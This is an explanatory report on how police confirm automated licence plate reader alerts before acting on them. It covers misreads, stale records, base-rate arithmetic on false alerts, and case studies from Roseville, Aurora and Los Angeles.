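# Confirmation procedures before acting on alerts from automated systems

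## How a plate reader produces an alert, and how an alert can be wrong

A confirmation step is a check that a person must make after an automated system raises an alert and before anyone acts on it. Many laws and office rules require one. When software flags a passing car as stolen, matches a face to a wanted man or marks a claimant as ineligible for a benefit, an official is supposed to check the alert before stopping the car, arresting the man or refusing the benefit. The assumption is that machines make mistakes and people can spot them. Whether they do depends a good deal on what they look at, because evidence that would expose one kind of mistake can be useless for finding another.

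A police plate reader is a camera with software that turns a photographed licence plate into text and compares the text with lists of plates that police want to find. American documents usually call it an ALPR, for automated license plate reader. *Clocking Flock*, an August 2026 article in the trade magazine *Security Management*, dates the technology to the 1970s. The International Association of Chiefs of Police estimates that about 40% of US law enforcement agencies were using it in some form by 2022. Plate readers leave unusually full records because each alert includes a photograph and the software's reading of it, so anyone with access can later check whether the two agree.

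### From photograph to stop

Suppose a car with the invented plate 7KLM402 drives past a camera on a roadside pole. In the United States, the camera may well be one of Flock Safety's. Flock started in 2017 by selling to homeowners' associations and now leases solar-powered cameras to 7,000 of the country's 17,000 or so law enforcement agencies. Other readers are mounted on patrol cars and scan parked and passing vehicles. Both kinds take a picture and store it with the place, date and time. Flock's software also records the car's make, colour and distinguishing features.

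Picture quality varies with light, weather and vehicle speed. Jon Polly, a security consultant interviewed by Security Management, doubts that Flock's hardware suits fast roads. He considers it closer to an ordinary surveillance camera than to specialised cameras that can capture plates at up to 200 miles per hour.

Next, character recognition software finds the plate in the image and converts it into text, often with a guess at the state that issued it. The following step uses the text rather than the image, so if the software produces 7KLM407, the system decides whether to raise an alert as if that were the car's actual plate number.

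The system compares this text with a hot list of plates that police want to be alerted to. Entries come from the FBI's National Crime Information Center, which holds the national file of stolen vehicles, from similar state databases, from notices about missing children and missing elderly people, and from officers who type in plates themselves. The match need not be exact. In June 2026, police in Plymouth, Minnesota, tracked a motoring journalist for days and then detained him and his wife in a shop's car park. He was driving a Range Rover on loan from the manufacturer, with the New Jersey plate 34 10 DTM, in which the middle digits are small. The plate reported stolen was 34 03 DTM. *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that the police report and the hot list held only "34 DTM", and that the software read only the large characters on the journalist's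 plate, so the system issued alerts. According to an explanation reproduced there, the system would have flagged the car even if the middle digits had been larger, because police sometimes have only part of a plate and want alerts for partial matches too.

When the system finds a match, it sends an alert, which police also call a hit, to a dispatcher or nearby officers. The Independent Institute, a think tank critical of the technology, points out that stops after plate-reader alerts are generally not routine. Officers who expect a car thief or a felony suspect may make a high-risk stop, in which they call for backup, draw their guns and order everyone out of the car. If a department has a confirmation step, it comes after the alert and before the stop.

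### Three claims and three checks

An officer who stops the car with plate 7KLM402 because of an alert is relying on three claims: that the software read the plate correctly, that the hot-list entry is true and current, and that the person in the car is the right one. Each claim needs a different check. A plate check compares the photograph, the listed plate and the actual car. A record check means asking the agency that made the entry whether it is still valid, which police call hit confirmation. A person check establishes whether the flagged person is the one connected with the offence, and it usually needs evidence from outside the plate reader, such as a witness's description or proof of where somebody was at the time.

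Doing one check carefully does not make up for skipping another. A dispatcher can compare the photograph with the list perfectly and still send officers after a car that the police returned to its owner last month. Brian Hofer, who runs the privacy group Secure Justice and has been held at gunpoint after a wrong alert, told CBS News' *When license plate readers get it wrong* that someone needs to verify each hit by hand, but that this is not enough because a plate can correctly match an incorrect entry. If each of the three claims held for nine alerts in ten, and the failures were unrelated, all three would hold for only about 73% of alerts.

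### The known errors, sorted by the claim that fails

A familiar plate-reader error is confusing similar characters, such as 0 and O, 2 and 7, or 8 and B. Dirt, glare or a plate frame makes this more likely. *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) lists many mistaken stops caused this way. It comes from the Institute for Justice, a law firm that is suing San Jose and Norfolk over their cameras. In Toledo, Ohio, in April 2024, a camera read a 7 as a 2, and officers held the driver at gunpoint, set a dog on him and jailed him for several hours. Two months later in Morristown, Tennessee, an O was read as a 0, and police pointed guns at two grandparents while their three-year-old granddaughter watched from the car. CBS News found that in Española, New Mexico, a final 2 was read as a 7, and officers handcuffed a twelve-year-old whose older sister was driving.

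If the software misreads a plate once because of its frame or typeface, it will tend to misread it again. TechSpot reports that a police supervisor in Roseville, California, joked about having memorised one driver's plate because the cameras had read its 9 as an 8 at least six times. Each time that driver passes a camera, someone in a hurry could act on a false alert without checking it.

A reader can also get every character right but the state wrong. Vehicles in two states can have the same plate characters, so the characters alone do not identify a car. In 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, stopped a mother and her family at gunpoint and made them, including a six-year-old, lie face down on hot pavement. An alert had matched their Colorado plate to a stolen motorcycle from Montana. The city settled for $1.9 million in 2024. Deputies in Sedgwick County, Kansas, made a related mistake in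 2023 after a camera failed to distinguish a temporary plate from a permanent one.

An alert can be wrong even when the camera reads the plate correctly, because the record behind it may be wrong. Sometimes the entry was false from the start. A court clerk in Gilpin County, Colorado, confused two similar plates when entering a warrant, and police then stopped the innocent driver, Kyle Dausman, several times. According to Gadget Review's *Database Error Leaves Colorado Driver Facing Repeated Police Stops*, local police could not take him off the statewide list. Checking his plate against the list would not have caught the error, since the listed plate was the one on his truck.

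In other cases the entry is a stale record, meaning it was once true and nobody removed it. Rental cars seem prone to this. Someone steals the car, police recover it, and the company rents it out again while the plate is still on the list. Hofer's own stop in 2018 began this way, as did the detention of two women in Greenville, South Carolina, in 2022.

A plate reader does not identify the driver, and police sometimes search without a plate number. In San Diego in 2025, officers were looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking but did not know its plate number. They used a Flock feature that searches by a car's appearance, and it found a different red Alfa Romeo, which had been five miles away when the crime happened. Officers arrested all three people inside, and one passenger spent nearly a month in jail. Checking the plate or the record could not have caught the error, because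 there was no plate number to compare and no database entry to look up. Evidence of where the three people had been could have helped.

A subtler error occurs when the alert identifies the right car but the wrong person is in it. In August 2025, police in Redmond, Washington, detained a suspect's father because data in the Flock system linked the son's vehicle to the father.

An alert can fail on more than one claim. The one for the Range Rover in Minnesota was wrong about both the plate and the record, because an incomplete entry matched an incomplete reading. Either one in full would have shown a difference. Still, asking which claim failed is more useful for judging a confirmation step than asking whether the human or the machine was to blame. Dausman's clerk and the officers in San Diego both made human errors, but no single check would have caught both.

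### Why an accurate reader can send mostly false alerts

When a reader is right 93% of the time, the percentage of its alerts that are right can be very different, though people tend to assume it is also 93%. A worked example shows why.

Suppose that cameras read a million plates, 50 of which are on the hot list, and that the software reads 93% of plates correctly. It recognises about 47 of the 50 listed plates, which produce true alerts, and misreads 70,000 plates overall. Nearly all the misreads trigger no alert because the wrong text doesn't match any listed plate. But if one misread in 1,000 happens to match a listed plate, there are 70 false alerts. Police then receive about 117 alerts, of which 70, or about 60%, are for the wrong car.

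The false-alert share, the proportion of alerts that are wrong, is thus 60%. The proportion of scans that cause a false alert is 70 in a million, or 0.007%. Both numbers are accurate for the same cameras on the same day. A vendor might quote the smaller one and a critic the larger one, but only the 60% is useful to an officer with an alert on the screen.

With *N* for the number of reads, *w* for the wanted cars among them, *e* for the share of plates misread and *c* for the chance that a misread spells a listed plate, the arithmetic is:

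- true alerts = *w* × (1 − *e*)
- false alerts ≈ *N* × *e* × *c*

Apart from the 93%, the inputs are invented, so it is worth seeing how far the answer moves when one of them changes.

| What changes | True alerts | False alerts | False-alert share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the case above) | 47 | 70 | 60% |
| 500 wanted cars pass instead of 50 | 465 | 70 | 13% |
| 5 wanted cars pass instead of 50 | 5 | 70 | 94% |
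| The software reads 99% of plates correctly | 50 | 10 | 17% |
| One misread in 100 spells a listed plate | 47 | 700 | 94% |

The share of alerts that are false varies widely. It differs between the second and third rows even though the equipment is identical. With the same camera and software, a town with few stolen cars on its roads will have a higher share of false alerts than a town with many. So the share that one police department measures does not apply to its neighbour, and a vendor cannot promise a particular share in advance.

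The one-in-1,000 figure depends partly on decisions that people make. A longer hot list makes a misread more likely to match a listed plate, and so does accepting partial matches, as in the Range Rover case. The Institute for Justice also found officers entering several variations of one plate, in part to allow for the software's misreadings, and each variation is another string that an innocent car might match. *Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?*, a blog post by the public-relations firm Red Banyan, which is not an authority on cameras, argues that misreads match listed plates more often than chance would suggest because they tend to involve look-alike characters. The argument has some merit, because a random string of seven characters usually belongs to no car, whereas swapping a 2 for a 7 in a real plate usually gives another plate that the state could have issued.

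Judging by the available figures, the example's share of wanted cars is reasonable, if a little low. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, reports that in Tiburon, California, about one in 10,000 of the 7.7 million scans a year had any connection to a crime or other public safety interest when the police collected them. That would be 100 in a million. Alert rates are higher at some big agencies. The ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Letter to Berkeley City Council* (2023), which opposed a plan to install cameras there, cites figures for 2016 and 2017 in which 0.06% of scans produced a hit for the San Bernardino County sheriff, 0.1% for Sacramento's police and 0.22% for the Los Angeles County sheriff. Those rates are between five and nineteen times the example's 117 alerts per million. However, they count true and false hits together, so someone would have to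 check the photographs to find out what share was false.

### What Flock's accuracy figure measures

The 93% is Flock's own claim, which the Institute for Justice describes as Flock's cameras accurately capturing 93 of every 100 plates that pass them. If that description is right, the other seven could be misreads, but they could also be plates that the camera missed or could not make out, and a plate with no reading cannot trigger an alert. The example above makes the pessimistic assumption that all seven are misreads. If only two were, the million reads would produce 20 false alerts instead of 70, and the false-alert share would fall to 30%. The Institute for Justice makes the same assumption when it applies the 93% to Flock's figure of more than 20 billion readings a month and gets well over a billion inaccurate ones.

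Flock has also claimed other accuracy rates, ranging from 93% to 99% at various times, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right*. Even at 99%, 20 billion scans a month would produce 200 million mistakes, as Hughes (2026) points out in *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras*. *In one California town, Flock misread license plates* (Mark, 2026) reports that Flock says its cameras get more than 96% of plate *characters* right in optimal conditions.

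A plate reader's accuracy is lower when measured by plate than by character, because a seven-character plate is read correctly only if all seven characters are. If errors in each character were independent, a 96% character rate would mean that about 75% of plates were read correctly (0.96 to the seventh power), and a 99% character rate would mean about 93%. Some of Flock's 93% and 99% figures may therefore describe the same performance in different units, though this is only an inference from the arithmetic and Flock may have meant something else. Real errors are not independent, since one smear of mud can obscure three characters at once, so more plates would be read correctly than this calculation suggests.

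Flock's website also claims that only nine of every million alerts it sends to police are flagged as inaccurate. Security Management could not verify this. Even if the figure is correct, it counts only reported errors. If an officer checks the photograph, sees an 8 where the alert has a B, and does not report it, that false alert is not counted. Police departments that inspected their own alerts found far higher error rates, so under-reporting is the most likely explanation for Flock's figure.

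### What police found when they looked

The best-known measurement comes from a randomised trial run by the police in Vallejo, California, who published it in 2018. *Why our Police Department Conducted Data-Driven and Experimental Trials*, a post on the website of the police-software company Mark43, describes the design. All the patrol cars in the trial carried plate readers, and the department chose at random which cars would have their alerts switched on. For the other cars, the system stored the data so researchers could retrieve it later. Because the department's records were poor, the team had to read almost every report to determine who had found each stolen car.

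Cars with working alerts were 140% better at detecting stolen vehicles, so the readers were useful despite a high share of false alerts. The team also found that between 35% and 37% of all hits were misreads. The ACLU's letter, citing the 2018 publication by Jason Potts, gives the figures as 37% for fixed readers and 35% for those on cars. These figures are a simple count of hits in one city, so randomisation adds no weight to them. Misreads could have been counted without an experiment, but according to the post, the department would not have known the figure without the trial.

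The post also mentions that the readers produced many alerts for lost or stolen plates, a large number of them duplicates, and that these may have desensitised officers to the hits that deserved attention. The trial did not measure this effect. If it is real, false and trivial alerts do harm even when nobody is stopped over them, because they make officers less attentive to later ones.

Menlo Park, a smaller city in the same region, had reported worse results in 2014. Between 1 July and 1 October, three readers mounted on police vehicles captured 263,430 plates and produced 141 hits. Privacy SOS, a civil-liberties blog, quotes the city's report, which found that the "vast majority" of the hits were false reads on further review. The readers led to one arrest and one recovered car that quarter. TheBlaze's *License Plate Readers in This City Track 263,430 Cars* gives the police spokeswoman's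 definition of a false read, in which the photograph shows one thing and the computer generates another, such as a B for an 8. The example's arithmetic applies here too. Even if all 141 hits had been wrong, the readers would have raised a false alert on only about one scan in 1,900.

Both cities used older equipment, and a reader bought now should do better. But age doesn't fully explain the misreads, since the Roseville Police Department found them in 71% of the alerts it reviewed from 2023 and 2024. All three counts also give only a minimum for the share of false alerts, because they treat an alert as correct whenever the plate was read correctly, even if the stolen car had already been returned to its owner.

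### Counting the stops that went wrong

No US agency keeps a national count of wrong alerts that someone acted on. The Institute for Justice has tried to build one from press reports and court records. In July 2026 it counted at least 27 innocent motorists who had been stopped, detained or arrested since 2018 after errors involving fixed plate readers, most of them since 2023. Machine error caused about a third of the cases. In the rest, people had entered wrong information or misinterpreted what the system showed them. In nearly two-thirds of the cases, officers pointed guns at someone before realising their mistake.

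The published list has since grown to 37 entries, running to September 2026, but the proportions refer to the original 27. It overlaps with the earlier tallies it builds on, including the dozen or more wrongful stops that CBS News verified, so these are not independent counts. Most of the 197 incidents in the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) concern officers who misused the cameras, for instance to follow former partners, so its total is not a count of mistaken alerts.

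The 27 cases show that each kind of error described above has led to police stops, but not how often. Calculating a failure rate would require the number of stops that police made because of alerts, and nobody has that number nationally. The Institute for Justice also thinks its list is an undercount, perhaps by a wide margin, and there is good reason to agree. According to 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People*, police in Los Angeles alone logged 161 alerts in two months of 2025 on correctly read plates of cars that turned out not to be stolen. Some of those alerts may not have led to a stop, and some may have come from cameras on patrol cars, which the Institute's list leaves out, but 161 is still far more than 27.

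The proportions in the list are as doubtful as the total. Mistaken stops that involve guns, children or lawsuits are more likely to be reported than those where a polite officer sends the driver on after two minutes, so two-thirds is probably too high for the share of mistaken stops at gunpoint. The split between machine and human error may also be skewed, since a misread is easy to prove from the photograph and a bad database entry can take months to trace. Sources can also disagree about the cause of an error. The Institute for Justice attributes the Cherry Hills driver's repeated stops to officers who put his plate on a Flock list by mistake, whereas Gadget Review, citing court records, traces the error to the Gilpin County clerk.

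Above all, the list cannot show how well confirmation works, because it includes a wrong alert only if every check failed or nobody made one. Alerts that a dispatcher rejected do not lead to lawsuits or news stories. Measuring the catch rate, the share of wrong alerts that checkers reject, requires records from a department that kept both the alerts and what its staff did with them.

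## Checking the plate: comparing the photograph, the list and the car

Roseville, California, has published both its alerts and their outcomes. In 2023 and 2024, its Flock cameras sent police 1,427 alerts about stolen cars and cars linked to felonies. Most were wrong, but by the department's count, none of the misreads led officers to stop anyone. This is the clearest public record of a plate check that worked, though it is weaker evidence than it seems.

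The Roseville Police Department requires these steps, in this order, before officers act on an alert:

1. A dispatcher looks at the photograph and decides whether the plate in it matches the plate on the hot list.
2. The dispatcher contacts the agency that listed the plate to ask whether police still want it.
3. If the plate appears to match, officers search the area where the camera photographed the car.
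4. An officer who finds the car looks at its plate and compares it with the listed one.
5. The officer reads the number aloud to the dispatcher.
6. Officers may stop the car only once the department has confirmed that there is still an active criminal violation associated with it.

If the plates differ, or the other agency no longer wants the car, officers are not allowed to stop it because of the alert. Contacting the other agency is a record check. The other steps all make the same comparison, each time with new evidence or a new person.

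Suppose the software misreads the plate 7KLM402 as 7KLM407, which belongs to a stolen car. If the photograph is sharp, the dispatcher sees the 2 and dismisses the alert before any officer looks for the car. But Carscoops reports that blurry images, as well as look-alike characters, caused misreads in Roseville. A dispatcher with a blurry image has only the picture the software misread, and may reasonably decide that the plate "appears to match". The officer behind the car has better evidence because they can see the plate itself.

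Reading the number aloud guards against a different mistake, which is seeing the number one expects. An officer who has just heard "7KLM407" over the radio, and expects to meet a car thief, can glance at 7KLM402 and misread it as the number the dispatcher gave. Saying each character makes that less likely and gives the dispatcher a chance to notice the 2. This works only if the officer reads the number from the car, since reading it off the screen just repeats the alert.

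The department also says that an alert is never the sole justification for a stop, and that officers must have independent reasonable suspicion (specific facts pointing to a crime) or probable cause, the higher standard needed for an arrest. For a stolen car, this can't add much to the six steps, because the reason for the stop is still that the plate is on the list, which the officers have confirmed.

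### What zero in 1,011 can prove

The department classed 1,011 of the 1,427 alerts (71%) as misreads and 416 (29%) as correct matches. An officer who acted on every alert without checking would have pursued a misread plate more than twice as often as a correctly matched one.

How good must the checkers have been to let none of the 1,011 through? Suppose that every misread had the same chance *p* of getting past them and causing a stop, and that the misreads were independent of one another. The chance of no stops at all is then (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 1,011 times. If *p* were 0.3%, that would come to about 5%. So with 95% confidence the slip-through rate was below about 0.3%, or roughly one misread in 340. (Statisticians have a shortcut for cases like this, the rule of three: divide 3 by the number of trials.)

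That would be a catch rate above 99.7%. But the calculation counts every misread as a test of the checkers, and many probably weren't. A false alert can cause a stop only if someone responds to it and finds the car, which may be miles away by then. If nobody follows it up, no driver is harmed, however careless the department is. Police forces leave many alerts alone. Guessing Headlights' *Oakland Police Swamped by Over One Million Camera Alerts* reports that Oakland's cameras produced more than 1.09 million hot-list alerts in 2025, and that police left certain stolen-vehicle alerts switched off because they could not respond to them all.

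The limit on the slip-through rate depends heavily on how many of Roseville's misreads could have ended in a stop if nobody had checked them:

| Misreads that could have led to a stop | Highest slip-through rate compatible with zero stops (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1,011 | 0.3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 20 | 14% |

The department's figures don't show which row is right or how many misreads each step caught. The dispatchers may have rejected all 1,011 from the photographs, or they may have left many for officers to catch on the street.

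The misreads weren't independent, either. At least six involved the driver whose plate the cameras kept misreading, and Jalopnik reports that officers now know to ignore alerts for that plate. Ignoring an alert from memory skips the check, so officers could miss a real theft. Jalopnik asks what would happen if someone stole that driver's car. And if the stolen car whose plate the software keeps reporting by mistake drove through Roseville, the true alert would look just like the false ones.

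The figures are the department's own, and they include a stop only if somebody connected it with a misread. An officer who pulled a driver over, saw the mistake and waved the car on after two minutes might not have written that down. The zero also covers only misreads, so it would not include a stop where the software had read the plate correctly but the car was no longer wanted.

Perhaps the most important weakness of Roseville's count of zero wrong stops is that nobody knows how many it would have had without its six steps. CBS News verified more than a dozen wrongful stops in a six-month investigation, while thousands of agencies use plate readers every day. Even if the true number were fifty times higher, most of those agencies would have had none, with or without a confirmation procedure.

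The Roseville record is good evidence that people can do the check routinely, and that a department can keep using cameras whose alerts are mostly wrong without stopping drivers over them. It is a weak measurement of the catch rate. Even if the counts are accurate, the record may overstate how well the procedure would work elsewhere, because staff who find a misread in seven alerts out of ten have good reason to look closely at the next one. Dispatchers with better cameras might look less carefully.

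### Flock's explanation, and what the checking costs

Flock attributes Roseville's problems to the city's request for a "particularly unique deployment", as quoted in Techdirt's *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time* (2026). Roseville's cameras photograph only the backs of vehicles because the city did not want to capture faces. Flock said that the hardware was older and that the cameras stood higher and further from traffic than it usually recommends. It also said that the cameras' performance had since improved significantly. The police department disputed this improvement, and Techdirt complains that Flock offered no evidence for it.

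Distance and old hardware could well produce blurry plates, so 71% is a poor guide to how often Flock cameras go wrong elsewhere. The explanation is weaker as a defence of the company. Jalopnik points out that Flock installs and maintains its own equipment, and asks why it did not replace the old cameras or help the city move them.

Whoever was at fault, the misreads took up staff time in Roseville. No source gives the length of a check, so these estimates use a guess of five minutes per alert. Roseville's 1,427 alerts come to about two a day, so checking them all would take about 60 hours a year, which a dispatch room can absorb. More than 620,000 of Oakland's alerts in 2025 concerned stolen vehicles or stolen plates. Checking those would take about 52,000 hours, or 26 people working full time for a year. A procedure that is easy at two alerts a day may be impossible at 1,700, and a department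 that can't keep up has to choose between checking badly and ignoring alerts.

Checking alerts cannot reduce the other kind of failure, missed cars. When the software misreads the plate of a wanted car, usually no alert goes out and the dispatcher has nothing to confirm. Techdirt reports that in at least two cases Roseville's cameras failed to produce a record of a criminal suspect's vehicle when officers needed one. In emails between the department and the company, supervisors complained about missed cars as well as misreads, and a Flock product manager wrote of building a system to detect misses automatically so that the company would not have to rely on customers to report them. But a customer learns of a missed car only by finding out some other way that it drove past. Roseville's count of 1,011 misreads is therefore fairly complete, but the number of missed cars is unknown.

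Roseville has kept the cameras. According to Carscoops, the city says that they have helped to solve crimes that might otherwise have remained unsolved.

### Aurora, 2020: the right characters on the wrong vehicle

Roseville's steps, as the department describes them, check whether one plate matches another. Officers can make that comparison correctly and still be wrong, as they were when they stopped a mother and her family at gunpoint in Aurora, Colorado. The fullest account of the stop is the Aurora Police Department's *General Offense Hardcopy* (2021), a file of reports that the officers involved wrote within a day or so.

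On the morning of 2 August 2020, a patrol officer and the recruit he was training received an alert for a blue Dodge Journey with the Colorado plate CNK737. He recognised the car, which had set off the reader several times in July. He kept the photograph on his screen to confirm the plate and saw that it showed a blue Dodge. The pair searched nearby car parks, and the recruit spotted the Dodge outside a thrift shop. The officer drove past slowly so that the recruit could read the plate, and it matched. He told the dispatcher that they had found the stolen vehicle, and they got out with guns drawn.

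The officers compared both the plate and the car with the photograph. Both matched, because the photograph was of that car. This confirmed that they had found the vehicle the camera had photographed, but nobody had yet looked at the description of the stolen vehicle.

The dispatcher's first answer did not correct the pair's mistake. A sergeant listening on the radio wrote that, before the high-risk stop, the pair repeated the plate and asked whether the plate or the vehicle was stolen, and the dispatcher answered "the vehicle". The patrol officer's own report describes a similar exchange after he had restrained the driver. In that account, the dispatcher first said that the vehicle was stolen, and shortly afterwards that the stolen vehicle was a yellow motorcycle. Whichever report has the timing right, the dispatcher's first answer was true in a narrow sense, because there was a stolen vehicle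 with the plate CNK737.

Another officer found the mistake while driving to the scene. He looked up the Colorado plate, and the reply contained two things: the registered owner of the blue Dodge, and an entry for a stolen vehicle with the same plate characters. Side by side, they look like this:

| | The car in the photograph | The listed stolen vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Plate characters | CNK737 | CNK737 |
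| Issuing state | Colorado | Montana |
| Plate type | Passenger car | Motorcycle |
| Make | Dodge | Honda |
| Year | 2009 | 2000 |
| Colour | Blue | Yellow |

Only one row matches, and it was the only one the plate reader had used. By the time the officers at the car heard the news, the driver and two of the girls were in handcuffs. Prosecutors later put the time in handcuffs at about eight and a half minutes, according to Denver7's *No charges for Aurora officers who handcuffed Black family*.

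### Was it a misread?

Several officers wrote that the alert was a misread, and one emailed the department's technical staff to have the car taken out of the system. The next day, the department said publicly that the officers may have got mixed up because the family's SUV had itself been stolen earlier that year (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2020). A lieutenant at the scene had made a similar guess, telling the driver that perhaps nobody had removed the car from the list. The police chief, Vanessa Wilson, gave 9NEWS a third explanation, that the readers at intersections "just read the numbers" and cannot recognise a state or tell a motorcycle plate from any other.

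The police file supports the chief. The photograph, the car and the stolen-vehicle entry all had the same characters, so the software had read the plate correctly. The owner's family had reported the car stolen on 2 February, but a supplementary report recorded its recovery on 5 February and the plate came back clear in Colorado, so the alert did not come from that theft. The live entry was for the motorcycle. The Weld County sheriff's office had made it on 6 April, and somebody had updated it as recently as 23 July. (The Inquirer's report that the motorcycle theft was reported on the Sunday of the stop does not fit the April date.) The reader matched the plate to a genuine entry without using the state, which would have distinguished the two vehicles.

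The label matters because it points to a remedy. A second look at the characters would have exposed a misread, and so would a better camera. Here the officers took that second look and became more confident in the alert. The sergeant who had been listening wrote that he "couldn't comprehend" how the vehicle could be clear and still show as a stolen hit. Repeated alerts made things worse. Roseville's officers learned to distrust an alert that kept coming back, whereas the patrol officer in Aurora took the July alerts as a reason to feel familiar with a stolen car, though each was the same bad match. According to the sergeant's report, the car had always turned off before officers could track it down, so several false alerts had already led to nothing, though no check had caught them.

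People who reviewed the stop disagreed about whether the officers could have known. Wilson said that they should have confirmed the car was stolen, and called their failure to do so the first mistake. Prosecutors found that the patrol officer had "no reasonable way to know" when he began the stop, and that both officers had followed their training. Sentinel Colorado reports that the officers did not check the plate against a national database, which would have shown that the state and make did not match. The prosecutors were deciding whether to bring criminal charges, and training and a dispatcher's "yes" matter a great deal to that decision. But Wilson was right that the officers could have checked that morning, since a colleague found the answer from a moving car.

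### What a complete plate check compares

In a complete check, the officer compares the car with every detail in the list entry: all the plate's characters in order, the issuing state, the type of plate, and the make, model and colour of the vehicle. The photograph helps the officer find the right car and see whether the software read the plate correctly, but it can't show which vehicle was stolen.

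Some of these comparisons are more conclusive than others. If the state is different, the plate is different and the alert is wrong. A different vehicle is less conclusive, because thieves move plates from one car to another. An officer who had compared the listed "yellow Honda motorcycle" with a blue Dodge might have concluded that the Dodge had a stolen plate. Looking up the plate's registration settles that question, and in Aurora it showed that Colorado plate CNK737 belonged on the Dodge. Vehicle type is still the easiest thing to check, because a dispatcher can tell a motorcycle from an SUV even in a picture too blurry to show whether a character is an 8 or a B.

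Written procedures differ in how much of this they cover. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Field Protocols* tell deputies to verify that the plate information matches the plate in the image and to confirm by computer or radio that the hit is still active. Aurora's officers could have passed both tests, because the characters matched and the entry was active. A deputy who ran the plate and read the whole reply would notice that the listed vehicle was a motorcycle, but one who asked a dispatcher for a yes or no might not. Roseville's published steps have the same gap. Its dispatchers and officers compare plates, and the agency that listed the Montana motorcycle would have confirmed that it was still wanted. An alert like Aurora's might have been counted among the 416 "correct matches".

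The Colorado Springs Police Department's *Automated License Plate Reader System (ALPRS)* (2026) requires officers to match the plate's characters and state of issue, then verify the information in the state or national database or another original source, before they contact anyone in the car. The second check is needed because some readers, like Aurora's in 2020, do not return a state for officers to match. The procedure does not tell officers to compare the vehicle with its description, although the database entry would show it to them. The Aurora police department's *Camera Technology* page now requires officers to confirm any plate-reader data before taking enforcement action. It does not specify what they must compare, and the officers in 2020 believed that they had confirmed the data.

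Even a full comparison can be inconclusive if the entry is incomplete. In the Range Rover case described by Schneier on Security, the police report had the same five characters as the hot list, so checking it would not have revealed the error. An officer who compared the car's plate with the entry character by character could have noticed that the plate had two more. But police also list partial plates on purpose, and then the extra characters are no reason to let a car go. Unless whoever makes the entry marks it as partial, the officer cannot tell whether characters were left out deliberately or by mistake.

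## Checking the record: asking whether the car is still wanted

A plate check can show that a car is the one on the list, but not that it still belongs on the list. Rules that tell officers to "verify" an alert often don't say how to find that out. An officer can run the plate through the database, which takes seconds, or ask the agency that made the entry whether it still wants the car. Only asking the agency checks the record, because a query returns an outdated entry as readily as a valid one. A query helps mainly when the plate reader is using an older copy of the list than the one in the database.

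### How hit confirmation works

The FBI runs the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), but it writes few of the entries. The police force that takes a theft report adds the car to the database. That force must keep the entry accurate and remove it as soon as it learns that the entry is no longer valid, according to the Texas Department of Public Safety's *Technical Contractor Employee Certification Reference Documentation*, which reprints parts of an older NCIC manual. The database may still list a car that a patrol officer found yesterday, so anyone relying on an entry is supposed to check with the force that made it.

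Suppose that police in one city have listed the car with plate 7KLM402 as stolen, and an officer in another state has found it. The exchange that follows is set out in the U.S. Department of Justice's *24x7 Hit Confirmation Requirements* (2020) and in Nlets' *Hit Confirmation Transactions (YQ/YR)*, a guide to the messaging network that carries the requests:

1. The officer's dispatcher sends a request to the city that listed the car. It gives the entry's NCIC number, the plate or vehicle number, and a priority.
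2. Staff in that city, or in another agency that covers for it, must be available at any hour. They check that the car is the one in the entry and that the theft report is still valid, and they decide how the car will get back to its owner.
3. They reply yes, no, or that they are still working on it.
4. If nobody replies, the dispatcher sends a second request, which also goes to the office that runs that state's link to the system. A third goes to the FBI as well.

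An urgent request, used when the hit is the only reason for holding someone, needs a response within ten minutes. A routine request needs one within an hour and is for cases that can wait, such as when police have recovered a car without a suspect or are already holding the person on local charges. Nlets counts it as a response if the other agency gives a time by which it will have an answer, so after ten minutes an officer may still not know whether the car is wanted.

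The request also leaves out details that could reveal a mismatch. For a stolen vehicle, the dispatcher enters the plate's characters or the vehicle identification number, and can enter the issuing state only when the request is about a stolen plate. A correct request from Aurora could therefore have led the staff who received it to confirm, accurately, that the Montana motorcycle was still wanted. They would have known that the car was a Dodge only if someone had said so in the remarks field.

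### Before the stop, or only before the arrest?

The manual's basic rule is that a hit alone is not probable cause for an arrest. It shows only that somebody may have filed a theft report or obtained a warrant. A confirmed hit can be probable cause, depending on the age of the entry. It would probably support an arrest if the car was stolen very recently, but it would not be enough if the theft was two years ago, because an innocent buyer may have the car by now.

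This rule concerns arrests, which come after a gunpoint stop. The Texas excerpts require immediate confirmation when police are detaining someone or could seize property, so that they know the hit is valid "before an arrest or seizure is made". The Illinois State Police's *LEADS Operating Manual Hit Procedure Chapter* (2021), written for users of the state's police database, is more explicit. Under it, a hit alone gives an officer reasonable grounds to detain people at the scene, but probable cause for an arrest or for recovering the car requires documented confirmation. Confirmation is the fifth of its seven steps for dispatchers, after they have given the officer the details of the hit.

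The Justice Department's fact sheet is less clear. It requires confirmation before "any official action", which could include a stop. But its examples are arresting a wanted person, detaining a missing one, seizing property and charging someone with violating a protection order, and the confirmation goes to the agency already "in contact with" the person or property. Together, these documents require confirmation before an arrest or seizure but not before a stop. Departments can be stricter. Roseville, for example, contacts the other agency first.

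Police can therefore follow the national procedure exactly and still point guns at a family in their own car. The procedure can prevent later harms, such as a night in jail or a wrongly impounded car.

There are practical reasons for the order. A car doing 60 miles an hour covers ten miles in ten minutes and may be in another police force's territory before anyone replies, but officers can usually watch a parked car while they wait.

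### The 161 cars in Los Angeles

*Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, has the largest published count of correct matches to wrong records. It covers August and September 2025, when the department's cameras read 210,568,103 plates. The review could examine only the alerts from cameras built into about 1,500 police cars. Those cameras sent officers about 50,180 alerts for 5,911 different plates. Many alerts were repeats, since several patrol cars at one scene may each photograph the same plate. Alerts led to the recovery of 337 stolen cars and to 74 arrests.

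In 161 cases, officers confirmed that the plate matched the list, but later investigation found that the car was not stolen. The review cites late updates to the list as one way this happens, but doesn't count how many of the 161 cases they explain. In a response quoted by 404 Media, the police department blames other jurisdictions or owners for delays in clearing a plate after a car is recovered.

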